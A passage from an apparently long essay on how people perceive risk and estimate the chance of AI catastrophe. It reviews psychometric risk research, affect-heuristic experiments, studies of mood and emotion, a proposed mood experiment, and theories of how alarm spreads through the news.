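| Dan | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 5, 5 |
| Average | 3, 3 | 5, 5 | 7, 7 |

The averages in the bottom row match perfectly, so their correlation is 1 and dread seems to explain 100% of the variance in risk. But across the twelve individual pairs of answers, the correlation is only 0.4, so dread explains 16% of the variance (0.4 squared). Among the four people's answers about nuclear power alone, the correlation is zero, so you couldn't predict how risky a person thinks it is from how much they dread it. Ann and Ben both dread it intensely, but one rates its risk 9 and the other 5.

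Yet Ben's ratings of dread and risk both rise from swimming to nuclear power, and so do everyone else's. In this example, dread fully explains why each person rates some hazards riskier than others, but not at all why people disagree about the risk of nuclear power. Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007), in *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, point out that critics often confuse these two questions. They agree that averaging inflates the relationships, but most studies that stopped averaging also switched from comparing hazards to comparing people, so the low figures may come partly from that switch. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) found that the classic dimensions explained differences between individuals better than researchers had supposed.

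If Ann, Ben, Cara and Dan had swapped pairs of answers within each column, the averages would have stayed the same, but the pattern in each person's answers would have broken down. Averages alone therefore cannot show whether each person's answers follow the pattern.

People disagree a good deal about risk. Fox-Glassman and Weber report a coefficient of agreement of 0.37 among the 33 people who judged risk, which means the rankings of two typical participants correlate at about 0.35. The average rankings from 1978 and 2013 therefore resemble each other much more closely than two participants' rankings from 2013 do.

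This matters for estimates of AI catastrophe, where the main puzzle is why people differ about the same hazard. The paradigm may explain why the public finds AI more alarming than food colouring, but it is much less useful for explaining why one person estimates a 1% chance of catastrophe and another estimates 50%.

### Do the two dimensions hold for newer hazards?

The original 30 items included nothing like a new pandemic. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) applied the nine measures to Americans' views of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. Catastrophic impact, dread and fatality grouped together for all four subjects, as did the two measures of knowledge. But for two of the four, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third dimension. People's sense of how deadly a disease was could be a poor guide to whether they felt able to avoid it. Views of AI might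 split in the same way, because whether people can keep control of it is a separate question from how much damage it could do.

In the largest test so far, *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) collected ratings of 1,004 possible sources of risk, including vaccination, nuclear energy and artificial intelligence. They call the collection the Basel Risk Norms. One group of 1,506 people rated how risky the items were, and another group of 2,360 rated them on the nine qualities. Two dimensions again captured almost 80% of the variation in the qualities, but the first accounted for most of that. The second captured only slightly more than the third, fourth or fifth, and it did not match the "unknown" dimension from earlier studies well. Newness, for example, was related to the first dimension at least as closely as to the second.

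Hussain and colleagues also tested whether the nine qualities are the best way to predict how risky people find something. They compared these with word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what words mean. A computer can work these out from which words appear near each other in huge amounts of text, or from free association, in which people say the first words that come to mind when they see a cue word. More than 90,000 volunteers had supplied the associations for an earlier project. The researchers fitted each model to some of the hazards and measured how well it predicted the others.

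| What the model used | Share of variance in average perceived risk it explained |
|---|---|
| Ratings on the nine classic qualities | 81.8% |
| Text and free associations together | 79.4% |
| The nine classic ratings and free associations together | 91.0% |

A model trained without any ratings of dread or control did about as well as the classic method. Combining the classic ratings with free associations did better than either, so the nine qualities leave something out. To find out what, Hussain and colleagues compared each model's errors with existing data on words, such as how pleasant or frightening people find them and how often they occur. The classic ratings had missed some of the feeling attached to words and nearly all of the effect of how common and familiar the words were. Adding the embeddings recovered much of both.

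These figures are impressive, but they are all for averages, so Sjöberg's objection applies to the 91.0% result as much as to the older ones. Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine differences between groups or individuals.

### Placing AI

AI is one of the hazards in the Basel Risk Norms, so people have rated it on the nine classic qualities. Hussain and colleagues analyse the hazards together, however, and their article does not give AI's own scores. Given the sample size, about 47 people would have rated AI on each quality. They would have done so by 10 October 2022, before the public launch of ChatGPT, so the scores would be a poor guide to opinion now. Placing AI on the map today requires evidence that researchers collected for other purposes, much of it indirect.

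The clearest evidence concerns how new and poorly understood AI seems. Young people interviewed for *The Acceptability of AI-Driven Resource Signposting to Young People*, a study of a mental health app, described AI as "the unknown". They knew that services such as YouTube used it but struggled to explain what it was, and one based part of their view on a *Mission: Impossible* film. In the focus groups for *Barriers and facilitators to healthcare artificial intelligence adoption in Wales*, sixth-form students and retired people both stressed AI's newness. One student expected the newness to wear off, as it had with earlier technologies. A retired participant wondered whether such worries were just "dinosaur thoughts", and said they had arrived sceptical but become less so during the discussion.

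Interviews like these do not give an average on a seven-point scale, but they suggest that AI would score high on "not known to the people exposed". That score might fall over time, since nuclear power moved a long way down the unknown dimension in 35 years. The other knowledge scale concerns what science knows. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) argues that modern AI systems are often "black boxes" whose behaviour can surprise their builders. If the public shares that view, it would also rate AI's risks as less known to science than those of nuclear power, which respondents thought science knew fairly precisely.

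How voluntary the risk from AI seems depends on what people think they are rating. One of the Welsh students thought AI in healthcare should be voluntary at first, which makes sense for a tool that a patient can refuse. But nobody can refuse an AI catastrophe, and people who have never used a chatbot would be as exposed as daily users.

Control is similarly ambiguous. *Suspicious of AI?*, a survey about conspiracy beliefs, included questions about whether AI makes people feel powerless and whether it makes important parts of their lives, such as work and family, feel uncontrollable. A person could answer "not at all" to both and still believe that nobody will be able to control AI systems much more capable than today's. Someone else could feel powerless because her employer introduced scheduling software, without ever thinking about extinction.

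The polls in the previous section give a rough indication of how Americans would rate AI's catastrophic potential. The 22% to 44% who called human extinction from AI at least somewhat or moderately likely would presumably put AI near 7 on the scale that runs from killing one person at a time to killing large numbers at once. If 30% of respondents chose 7 and the other 70% chose 3, the average would be 4.2, almost the same as the 4.10 for motor vehicles, though hardly anyone thinks of AI and cars as similar dangers. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) warns that an average over the whole population will conceal any distinct groups within it that each have their own consistent pattern of concerns.

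The remaining qualities are dread, severity and the timing of harm. Some young people interviewed for the mental health app study were anxious about what AI might be capable of, but those interviews cannot show whether most people dread AI or can think about it calmly. A question about an AI catastrophe already specifies a very severe outcome, whereas the worst harm most everyday uses of AI could do is much milder. The timing scale measures whether death or injury comes at once or later, and harm from AI could do either.

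AI therefore probably ranks high on the unknown dimension. It could rank almost anywhere on dread, because "AI" covers both a tool that recommends videos and a system that might escape human control. Existing research is mostly about the tools. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence*, for example, examined 64 studies, focusing on AI built for particular tasks. Researchers who wanted to measure dread of an AI catastrophe would have to ask about that specifically, and about ordinary AI separately.

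A high risk rating may not reflect alarm. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of attitudes to military AI in nine countries, found that people who saw AI as riskier were more supportive of its military uses, the opposite of what its researchers expected. It offers several explanations, including that some people call AI risky when they mean that it is powerful and important, and that some fear what rival countries will do with it.

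### A general alarm, or a dangerous technology?

If a good survey found that advanced AI scored as high on dread as nuclear power, one explanation would be the affect heuristic, in which people judge how risky something is by how they feel about it. Someone who feels uneasy about AI might rate it uncontrollable, catastrophic and frightening, with all three ratings reflecting the same unease. The other explanation would be that advanced AI really is hard to control and could kill a great many people, and that people dread it because they recognize this.

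Both explanations have supporters in the public debate. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down the arguments people make about AI risk. One is that the public's fear is "culturally conditioned" rather than based on a rational assessment. Another is that a superintelligent system that escaped control would do irreversible harm, so there would be no second chance. *Three Lenses* compares AI with nuclear technology for the same reason, and adds that AI spreads more easily because it does not need rare materials.

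Some survey evidence fits the alarm explanation. When Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decision-making, asked people how concerned they were about 16 issues with AI, the answers mostly rose and fell together, and one factor dominated. People who worried about job losses also tended to worry about plagiarism, though the two problems have little to do with each other. A general feeling about AI would produce this pattern, but so would a reasonable belief that AI companies are careless, since carelessness would make many different harms more likely. The pattern could also come partly from some people choosing high numbers for every issue.

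Changes in the map's ratings have only sometimes matched changes in the danger. Vaccinations became safer and more effective after 1978, yet respondents in 2013 rated them higher on both dread and unknown risk than respondents had in 1978. Wong and Yang (2023), in *Risk Perception of the COVID-19 Vaccines*, found the same trend in a national survey from August 2021. Alarm about vaccines evidently grew for reasons other than the danger. Commercial aviation also became much safer, but its dread score fell. Spray cans fell on unknown risk after governments regulated the chemicals in them. In those two cases, public perception seems to have followed the actual risk, although Fox-Glassman and Weber caution that they cannot prove what caused any of these shifts.

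Accident statistics show that flying became safer, and medical research shows the same for vaccines, so people can check whether the public rates these risks too high. AI catastrophe has no such record, so nobody can check the public's rating of it in the same way.

Unease might make people rate AI as uncontrollable and catastrophic, or people might see that AI is uncontrollable and therefore dread it. The ratings alone cannot show which, because both explanations predict the same correlation with dread. Marris, Langford and colleagues (1997), in *Exploring the “Psychometric Paradigm”*, questioned the assumption that these qualities belong to the hazards themselves, when they might depend on who is rating them. Both explanations of the correlation could also be partly right. A person might dread AI for a good reason and then, because of that dread, rate it worse than the evidence warrants.

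The nine scales also don't measure how likely a catastrophe is. An asteroid large enough to end civilisation would score near the top for catastrophic potential and near the bottom for control, but the chance of one hitting the Earth this century is tiny. Someone could accept that advanced AI has every property on the dread dimension and still think a 5% estimate of the chance of catastrophe is far too high or far too low.

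An experiment can test the role of emotion more directly than a survey, because it can change how people feel without changing what they know. In *Judging dread*, Griffiths (2015) asked 1,838 people from 28 countries about the qualities behind dread, using neutral wording for some and emotional wording for others. The emotional wording mostly affected ratings of personal control and choice. It did not change estimates of how severe the consequences would be, and severity influenced the dread dimension much more than control or choice did. Griffiths concluded that what researchers call dread is mainly an unemotional judgement about how bad the consequences are.

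If that holds for AI, high scores for catastrophic potential would mostly reflect beliefs, and a feeling of helplessness would show up in the scores for control. But Griffiths used six hazards whose places on the older map were already known. Most people have some idea of what a plane crash or a nuclear accident would involve, whereas they have to imagine the consequences of advanced AI, so their feelings may have more influence on how severe they expect those consequences to be.

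## Do feelings about AI, and passing moods, change how risky it seems?

Research on how feeling affects judgements of risk grew out of a puzzle about ordinary hazards.

In reality, risk and benefit tend to go together, because governments would probably ban anything dangerous that did nobody any good. People accept the dangers of surgery and cars, for example, because both are so useful. Yet Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, found that the riskier an activity seems to people, the less good they think it does. People who liked an activity tended to rate its risks as low and its benefits as high, and people who disliked it did the reverse.

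The affect heuristic would explain this. Suppose a man who dislikes pesticides is asked in a survey how risky they are. He answers from that feeling and says "very". Asked next how beneficial they are, he answers from the same feeling and says "not very", without comparing crop yields with poisonings. His two answers are opposites even if pesticides are in fact both dangerous and useful.

### Rushed ratings and one-sided texts

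Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, tested this explanation in two ways. They first asked 54 psychology students in Western Australia to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, from bicycles to chemical plants. For 28 of the students, the computer started beeping if they hadn't answered within 5.2 seconds. The other 26 had no time limit. Rushed students would have little time to weigh pros and cons, so they should rely more on feeling, and their ratings of risk and benefit should be more strongly opposed.

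The results went that way, though not by much. Within each student's ratings, the correlation between risk and benefit averaged −0.45 for the rushed group and −0.33 for the others, a difference that was only borderline significant. The researchers also calculated the correlation across students for each item, and it was more negative under time pressure for 19 of the 23 items. For alcoholic drinks it was 0.07 without time pressure and −0.71 with it, but each group had fewer than thirty students, so the figure for any one item could easily be off by a lot.

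In the second, more informative experiment, 213 University of Oregon students rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read a short text about each that covered only its risks or only its benefits, and rated everything again. One text described nuclear power's good safety record and the federal inspectors at every plant. After reading it, students lowered their average rating of nuclear power's risk from 7.48 to 6.61 and raised their average rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text had not mentioned any benefits.

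This was only a tendency. The texts changed the intended rating in half of all attempts. When they did, the other rating moved in the predicted direction 45% of the time, moved in the opposite direction 23% of the time, and otherwise did not change.

More than twenty years later, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people, half of them American and half British. They preregistered it, which means that they published their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. The affect heuristic predicts how each kind of text should change the rating that the text did not discuss:

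| The text described | Rating the text did not discuss | Predicted change | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit | Down | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit | Up | +0.74 |
| High benefit | Risk | Down | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk | Up | −0.14 |

Three of the four predictions held, but people who read that a technology had few benefits did not come to think it more dangerous. Finucane and colleagues had seen signs of the same result for nuclear power and food preservatives.

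Efendic and colleagues also report correlations of −0.87 in the American sample and −0.84 in the British one, against about −0.75 in the original. Each comes from only twelve points, one for each combination of text and technology, and each point averages about 190 people. Averaging across people tends to produce correlations this strong, as the previous section explained. The changes in the table are a better guide to the size of the effect, and they range from about half a point to one point on a ten-point scale.

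If the pattern carries over to AI, someone who hears that AI will cure diseases may come to see it as safer, and someone who hears that it could escape control may come to see it as less useful. But hearing that AI is overhyped and of little use would not make it seem more dangerous.

### A feeling or a verdict?

These experiments show that judgements of risk and benefit affect each other. It is less clear whether feeling links the two, because people could reach the same answers by reasoning.

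Someone asked how risky natural gas is might weigh its good and bad points, decide it is worth having, and answer "not very risky", meaning that the risk is small compared with the benefits. Finucane and colleagues call this a judgement of "net riskiness". The person could change that answer after learning something new about the benefits, without relying on feelings. Efendic and colleagues suggest an even simpler possibility, that many people take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good".

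Some of the texts may also have contained relevant evidence. According to the one on the benefits of nuclear power, it frees a country from importing oil. Participants were rating the effects on American society as a whole, and dependence on foreign oil is a danger to a society, so a reader may have had good reason to lower her estimate of the risk.

Time pressure does not show whether feelings drive risk judgements, because people can recall a judgement they have already made as quickly as they can consult a feeling. Finucane and colleagues accept that neither of their experiments rules out a reasoned explanation. Efendic and colleagues describe their results as consistent with the affect heuristic but not direct evidence for it, and they mention a later experiment in which changing what people recalled influenced their risk judgements more than changing how they felt did.

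If people answer a question about AI's risk with their overall opinion of AI because they misunderstood the question, a pollster can fix much of the problem by explaining that "risk" means only the chance of harm. But a clearer question might not help if they are answering from a feeling about AI. Either way, a translator who dislikes AI because it took most of her work may rate dangers that have nothing to do with translation higher.

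### Seventy-one statements about AI

Ratings of AI follow the usual pattern, in which people who see more risk tend to see less value. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Eyes of Society*, Gabbiadini, Durante and colleagues (2024) surveyed roughly 290 people, mostly young Europeans, on how risky and how valuable AI in general is for society. The correlation between the two ratings was −0.31, though many people rated both high.

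*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) is a much more detailed study from Germany. The researchers wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years and had 1,100 people each rate a random 15. Respondents judged whether each development would happen, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and whether it was positive or negative overall. The researchers rescaled all the answers to run from −100% to +100%.

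They then tried to predict the average overall rating of each statement from its average risk and benefit, with this formula:

overall rating ≈ −0.504 × risk + 0.710 × benefit

Each quantity is in standard deviations, which measure how widely the 71 statements spread. If one statement is a standard deviation riskier than another but equally useful, its overall rating is about half a standard deviation lower. Risk and benefit together accounted for 96.4% of the variation in the averages. This close fit suggests that respondents were more or less giving the same judgement three times, as both the affect heuristic and the net verdict predict.

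Brauner and colleagues treat perceived risk and benefit as causes of the overall rating. In the affect heuristic, people instead start with an overall feeling and judge risk and benefit from it. Either order would produce the same correlations.

What respondents expected to happen hardly entered into it. Across the 71 statements, expectation had a correlation of only 0.05 with the overall rating, and of 0.15 with risk, neither of them distinguishable from zero. Some individual statements show how far the two came apart:

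| In ten years, AI… | Will it happen? | Risk | Benefit | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| independently drives automobiles | +68.9% | +36.1% | +22.3% | +3.6% |
| is misused by criminals | +67.7% | +68.4% | −27.0% | −66.1% |
| escapes human control | +18.1% | +57.2% | −23.8% | −45.8% |
| destroys humanity | −19.8% | +42.3% | −29.4% | −43.4% |
| decides about our death | −33.3% | +50.5% | −43.2% | −51.4% |

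Respondents thought self-driving cars and criminal misuse were about equally likely, though they felt very differently about them. They disliked the loss of control and the destruction of humanity almost equally, but tended to think loss of control was likely and the destruction of humanity unlikely. Feelings may therefore affect how bad people think an outcome would be more than how likely they think it is. That would matter a great deal for estimates of AI catastrophe, because the severity of the outcome is already specified and people estimate only its probability.

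This conclusion is tentative for several reasons. Participants rated the predictions on a scale from "will not happen" to "will happen" rather than giving probabilities. A zero correlation could also result from two effects cancelling out, if some people expect what they fear and others expect what they hope for. And when Brauner and colleagues compared people instead of statements, those who expected more of the predictions to come true did rate AI as somewhat riskier (a correlation of 0.21) and slightly more useful (0.14). They may have believed that AI would be powerful, for good and ill.

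The ratings of risk are hard to interpret too. The destruction of humanity scored 42.3%, lower than AI deciding whom to hire and fire (58.0%). People can't have thought that losing a job is worse than everyone dying, so they probably rated the destruction of humanity lower because they thought it unlikely. If so, their ratings combined badness and probability, in proportions that varied from one statement to the next.

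### What people feel about AI

Attitude surveys like this one do not record emotions, but a YouGov poll of 1,099 American adults did. The poll, taken between 31 March and 2 April 2026, let people choose any number of ten feelings about advances in AI. The most common were cautious (54%), concerned (47%) and sceptical (38%). Fewer people were curious (31%), hopeful (23%), scared (23%) or excited (16%).

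People who ticked any feelings chose about three on average, so many don't have a single feeling about AI that could influence all their other views of it. Caution and scepticism are also closer to attitudes than to emotions, and people can be cautious about AI whether they think the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% or 20%. Fewer than one in four chose the word closest in meaning to dread.

In the same poll, 46% expected AI to have negative effects on society, but only 28% expected negative effects on their own lives. The share expecting positive effects was 31% for both. Van der Bles and colleagues found a similar gap among Dutch students, who thought the average person ran into far more trouble than they did. Much of the gloom about AI may be gloom about society, some of which could come from sources other than AI.

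### Sad stories and unrelated dangers

Psychologists call an emotion integral if it comes from the thing being judged, and incidental if it carries over from something unrelated. An engineer's unease after watching an AI system misbehave for months is integral, while unease left over from a sad film is incidental. The experiments with texts about nuclear power can't separate the two, because the texts changed feelings by supplying information.

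In the classic 1983 experiments on incidental feeling, Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky gave people short stories written like newspaper reports, some of which described one person's death in upsetting detail. Readers then estimated how many Americans die each year from various causes. Those who had read a sad story gave higher estimates than those who had not, and the increase was about as large for causes unrelated to the story. A sad story in which nobody died had a similar effect, and a happy story lowered the estimates.

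After their mood changed, people who had learned nothing about, say, floods came to think that floods kill more people each year. This suggests that mood can affect estimates of how often something happens, as well as how bad it seems. If so, it could also affect estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe.

Later research gives mixed support, mostly from experiments that did not repeat Johnson and Tversky's. Efendic and colleagues cite work in which a bad mood with an unrelated cause strengthened people's tendency to judge riskier things as less beneficial. They also asked their own American participants how pleasant they felt. The tendency was slightly stronger among people in a more pleasant mood, contrary to what the earlier work would suggest. But few participants felt bad, and because the study measured moods without changing them, some other difference between cheerful and gloomy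 people could have produced the result.

In a series of experiments, Alempaki and co-authors reminded more than 1,900 people of a positive or a negative experience. The reminders had no systematic effect on how much risk people were willing to take, though people who felt better did take more risk. Willingness to take a risk is different from an estimate of its size, because a frightened gambler and a calm one can agree on the odds and still bet differently. These experiments are therefore only indirect evidence against Johnson and Tversky's result.

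### Fear and anger

Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner argued in *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001) that the effect of an unpleasant feeling on estimates of danger depends heavily on which feeling it is. In their theory, the appraisal-tendency framework, each emotion comes with a way of seeing a situation that people carry into their next judgement. Frightened people see events as uncertain and beyond anyone's control. Angry people, much like happy people, feel sure about what happened and think someone can do something about it. Fear should therefore make people more pessimistic about unrelated dangers, and anger should make them more optimistic.

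They reported four studies that fitted the theory. In the first, 75 students chose between a safe and a risky programme for fighting a disease. The fearful students chose the safe programme, while the angry ones chose the risky one. The second had 601 students compare their own chances of various life events with other people's. The third used 118 people chosen for being especially fearful, angry or happy. These three studies measured how fearful or angry people usually are. Only the fourth induced the emotions, so it is the only one that can show that an emotion caused a change.

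Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025) repeated the first three studies with 780 Americans in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*. The psychologist Chris Chambers, who oversaw the peer review, titled his summary *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework* (2024). Fearful people were less optimistic about their futures in general, as the theory predicts. Angry people were more willing to gamble in the disease problem, but fearful people were not less willing.

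In the raw data, angrier people were slightly less optimistic (a correlation of −0.15), the opposite of what the theory predicts. But angry people also tended to be fearful (a correlation of 0.54). The prediction held only after Lu and colleagues adjusted for fear and happiness. Among people who were equally fearful and equally happy, the angrier ones were more optimistic.

The theory failed for bad events, such as a heart attack or a car accident. Fearful people and angry people were both more pessimistic about these (correlations of −0.36 and −0.28 with optimism), even after the statistical adjustment. The theory held for events whose certainty and controllability were ambiguous, where angry people were the more optimistic group after the adjustment. An AI catastrophe is both bad and ambiguous, so these results support opposite guesses about how anger would affect estimates of it.

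The measure also cannot be used for extinction. Participants rated whether each event was more or less likely to happen to them than to other people like them, but extinction would be equally likely to happen to everyone.

Lu and colleagues did not repeat the fourth study, the one that could show causation, because they thought it belonged in a well-controlled laboratory. Matsumoto and Wilson (2022) did induce emotions, in 307 students. Students in a neutral state scored lowest on a questionnaire about willingness to take risks, and anger, fear, disgust, happiness and sadness all raised the scores. That does not fit a theory in which fear makes people cautious, but this study, too, measured appetite for risk rather than estimates of probability.

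YouGov's list of ten feelings did not include anger. Someone angry with AI companies over jobs or copyright would have had to choose "concerned" or "sceptical" instead, so the poll can't show how much of the public's unease is anger.

### After September 11

In the largest experiment on fear and anger, Lerner and her colleagues questioned a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88 through devices connected to their televisions at home. They did this in November 2001, two months after the attacks on New York and Washington. The researchers write, in an account reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Security Perception* (2008), that they first tested news clips about the attacks to find some that frightened people and others that made them angry.

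*Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* reports that fear raised people's estimates of risk and their plans to take precautions, while anger lowered both. This held both for emotions the clips produced and for those people already had. Men gave less pessimistic estimates than women, and differences in emotion accounted for 60% to 80% of that gap.

This is stronger evidence than a classroom study because it asked a large sample of ordinary people to estimate the probabilities of real events that mattered to them. It also supports the prediction about anger and a bad event that later failed in the replication by Lu and colleagues. The results could differ because this study induced anger about the event people were judging, while the replication measured how easily people get angry in general.

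That difference limits what we can learn from the experiment about passing moods. The clips showed the September 11 attacks and the questions were about future attacks, so the fear was integral. The footage may also have reminded viewers how many people had died or how easily the hijackers had got through, which is some evidence about the risk. The experiment is therefore a good model of how alarming news about AI affects people's estimates, but not of how a bad day does.

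*Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) used estimates from 973 people, who each judged five terror-related events and three routine risks, such as other violent crime. People who lived within 100 miles of the World Trade Center gave different estimates for terrorism from those who lived further away, but not for the routine risks. A general gloom of the kind that Johnson and Tversky found would have affected the routine estimates too, whereas people near the site had a specific reason to worry about terrorism.

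The Washington Post's *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (2003) reported that people put the chance that terrorism would directly affect them in the next year at 20%, and the chance for the average American at 48%. Lerner told the newspaper that there was "an overwhelming overestimation of risk". Unlike estimates of AI catastrophe, these could be checked after a year, and nothing close to a fifth of Americans had suffered an attack. Fear was probably not the only cause. As the 2022 survey with percentages and odds showed, people answering in percentages can give very high figures for rare events even in calm times. Emotion about one's own danger also explains little of the gap between 20% and 48%, since the higher figure was for somebody else.

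### How far could a mood move a poll?

A passing mood could change one person's answer but barely move a poll's average, because some respondents will have slept badly and others will have just had good news. If a bad mood adds three points to someone's estimate and a good mood subtracts three, the effects largely cancel out across a thousand people, though they make the answers more scattered.

Moods can distort polls when many people share them, as they did in November 2001. If gloom raises a person's estimate by three points and cheerfulness lowers it by three, and the public goes from two-thirds gloomy and one-third cheerful to the reverse, the average estimate falls by two points although nobody has learned anything about AI. That would be a large error if the true average opinion were 2% and a small one if it were 30%, but it could not explain the gap between people who say 1% and people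 who say 50%.

The three points are invented. The mood experiments didn't ask about AI, and Brauner and colleagues asked about AI but didn't try to change anyone's mood. A lesser-known study may have done both, but the well-known ones don't show how much an induced mood would change a person's estimate of AI catastrophe.

### An experiment on mood and AI catastrophe

The experiment would not be difficult to run. Researchers would randomly assign people to watch one of four short films, either a neutral one, a sad one about a bereavement, a frightening one about a climbing accident, or an infuriating one about a landlord who cheats his tenants. None of the films would mention technology. Everyone would then estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, with the term defined on the screen. Half would answer in percentages and half in odds, to check whether the films' effect depends on the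 answer format.

The other questions matter as much as the main one. Participants should also estimate the chances of an unrelated disaster, such as a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity, and of something good, such as a cure for most cancers. They should then rate how bad an AI catastrophe would be. Comparing the sad group with the neutral group would help to separate several explanations:

| The sad group's answers, compared with the neutral group's | Likely explanation |
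|---|---|
| Higher for AI catastrophe and the pandemic, lower for the cure | Sadness carried over to anything good or bad |
| Higher for all three | The film changed how people used the answer scale |
| Higher for AI catastrophe only | The film reminded people of AI in some way |
| The same probabilities, but a worse rating for how bad a catastrophe would be | Feeling colours badness and not probability |

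If sadness and anger affect estimates only by being unpleasant, the groups that watched the sad and infuriating films should both give higher estimates of catastrophe than the neutral group. If Lerner and Keltner are right, the infuriated group should give lower estimates than the neutral group.

Size is the main practical obstacle. A common rule of thumb for comparing two groups is that each needs about

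*n* = 16 × (*s* / *d*)²

people, where *s* is the standard deviation of the answers and *d* is the difference that researchers want to be able to detect. Suppose that answers in percentages have a standard deviation of 25 points, which is plausible when some people say 1% and others say 80%. Detecting a three-point difference would take about 1,100 people in each group, or 4,400 for the four films, and twice that to test both answer formats. With 50 people in each group, researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 14 points. A small experiment that found nothing would therefore be almost uninformative, and a small one that found something would probably exaggerate its size.

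Researchers could also test whether people mistake the source of their feelings. Before asking about AI, they would ask a random half of the viewers how the film had made them feel. People who have just noticed that a film made them sad are less likely to attribute their sadness to AI, so if misattribution contributes to the effect, the effect should be smaller in that half.

Even a large, careful experiment would test only moods that last minutes. A country's pessimism can last for years, and over that time it may become part of people's beliefs about governments, companies and technology. To study that, researchers would have to ask the same people the same questions about mood and AI over several years, and check whether estimates of catastrophe rise and fall with general pessimism when there is little news about AI.

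## Do warnings and headlines raise the estimates?

A mood can distort a poll only if many people share it, and news is one way it spreads. A film in a psychology laboratory reaches a few hundred people, while one AI researcher's resignation posts reached more than 100 million people overnight in September 2026. Two theories describe how alarm spreads through a population, both written with older hazards such as toxic waste and nuclear power in mind.

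### Amplifiers and cascades

The geographer Roger Kasperson and seven colleagues, including Paul Slovic, published the social amplification of risk in 1988. Their theory runs roughly like this:

1. Something happens, such as an accident or a worrying scientific report, and somebody describes it.
2. Journalists, scientists, officials, campaigners and friends pass the description on. Each of them keeps some of it, drops some and adds a judgement.
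3. The people who hear these versions interpret them in the light of what they already fear and whom they already distrust.
4. They act on their interpretation by protesting, selling their houses or demanding new laws.
5. Their actions have effects of their own, which Kasperson and colleagues compare to ripples on a pond. The effects reach people who had nothing to do with the original event, and each one is a new event for journalists to describe.

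In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident killed few people, if any, but it led to stricter rules and more expensive reactors, and it hardened opinion against nuclear power far from Pennsylvania. A danger can also seem smaller than it is when it gets little attention. Radon, a natural radioactive gas that collects in houses, causes thousands of lung cancers a year but rarely makes the news.

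The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described the availability cascade in 1999. Suppose some families live near an old landfill and nobody knows whether it is harmful. Ines, whose child is sick, says it is. Tom has no opinion, so he believes her and repeats the claim. Wei was inclined to think the landfill safe, but he gives way because two neighbours disagree with him. A fourth neighbour hears three people agree and can't tell that only Ines had a reason of her own. A fifth still has doubts but keeps quiet, because arguing with the mother of a sick child looks heartless. Each retelling also makes sick children easier to call to mind, and people judge how common something is partly by how easily they think of examples. This is the availability heuristic, which gives the cascade its name. Campaigners and politicians who understand this process can deliberately start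 or prolong a cascade.

Tom and Wei sincerely believe what they say, but on much thinner evidence than the street's agreement suggests. The fifth neighbour doesn't hold the opinion that a pollster would record for him. Polls about AI could also misrepresent what people think. Rethink Priorities suspected that some people in Britain left AI off their lists of extinction risks because they feared looking silly. If a wave of warnings makes the idea respectable, more people will admit to a worry they already had, and the polls will rise even if nobody has changed their mind.

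Neither theory implies that the alarm is false. Kuran and Sunstein accept that a cascade can draw attention to a real danger that people had neglected. Early critics of Kasperson and colleagues objected that "amplification" suggests a true signal that society then distorts, and nobody knows the true risk of AI catastrophe.

### Fear of war in the 1980s

Americans' worry about nuclear war rose and fell within a few years in the 1980s. Gallup regularly asked people to name the country's most important problem. In its yearly summaries, fear of war was not among the top two answers in 1983. It came second in 1984 and first in 1985, and by 1987 it was out of the top two again.

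In the early 1980s the United States was building new missiles, and in June 1982 hundreds of thousands of people marched in New York for a freeze on nuclear weapons. In November 1983 about 100 million people watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) credit the film with making the public care more about nuclear war. They think it worked because viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War, whereas AI catastrophe has no such precedent.

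Gallup's rankings have other possible explanations, though. Unemployment fell from nearly 11% at the end of 1982 to just over 7% two years later, so war may have moved up the list partly because people worried less about jobs. Relations with the Soviet Union also got worse in 1983 and improved after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, so the public may simply have been reacting to events. But the two countries' arsenals were still near their peak size when the fear subsided.

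In September 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty correctly guessed that it was a malfunction. The public learned of this only after the Cold War, so one of the best reasons for alarm played no part in Americans' fear of nuclear war at the time. They were frightened in roughly the right years without knowing how close an accident had come, which is a reason not to judge a wave of fear only by the quality of the information that set it off.

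### Headlines, messages and a talk

Experiments can separate the effect of headlines from that of other events. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Some participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others saw headlines about its benefits or about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, the catastrophic headlines increased people's fear of catastrophe. But even after reading them, participants remained much more worried about present problems, such as biased decisions and job losses, than about catastrophe.

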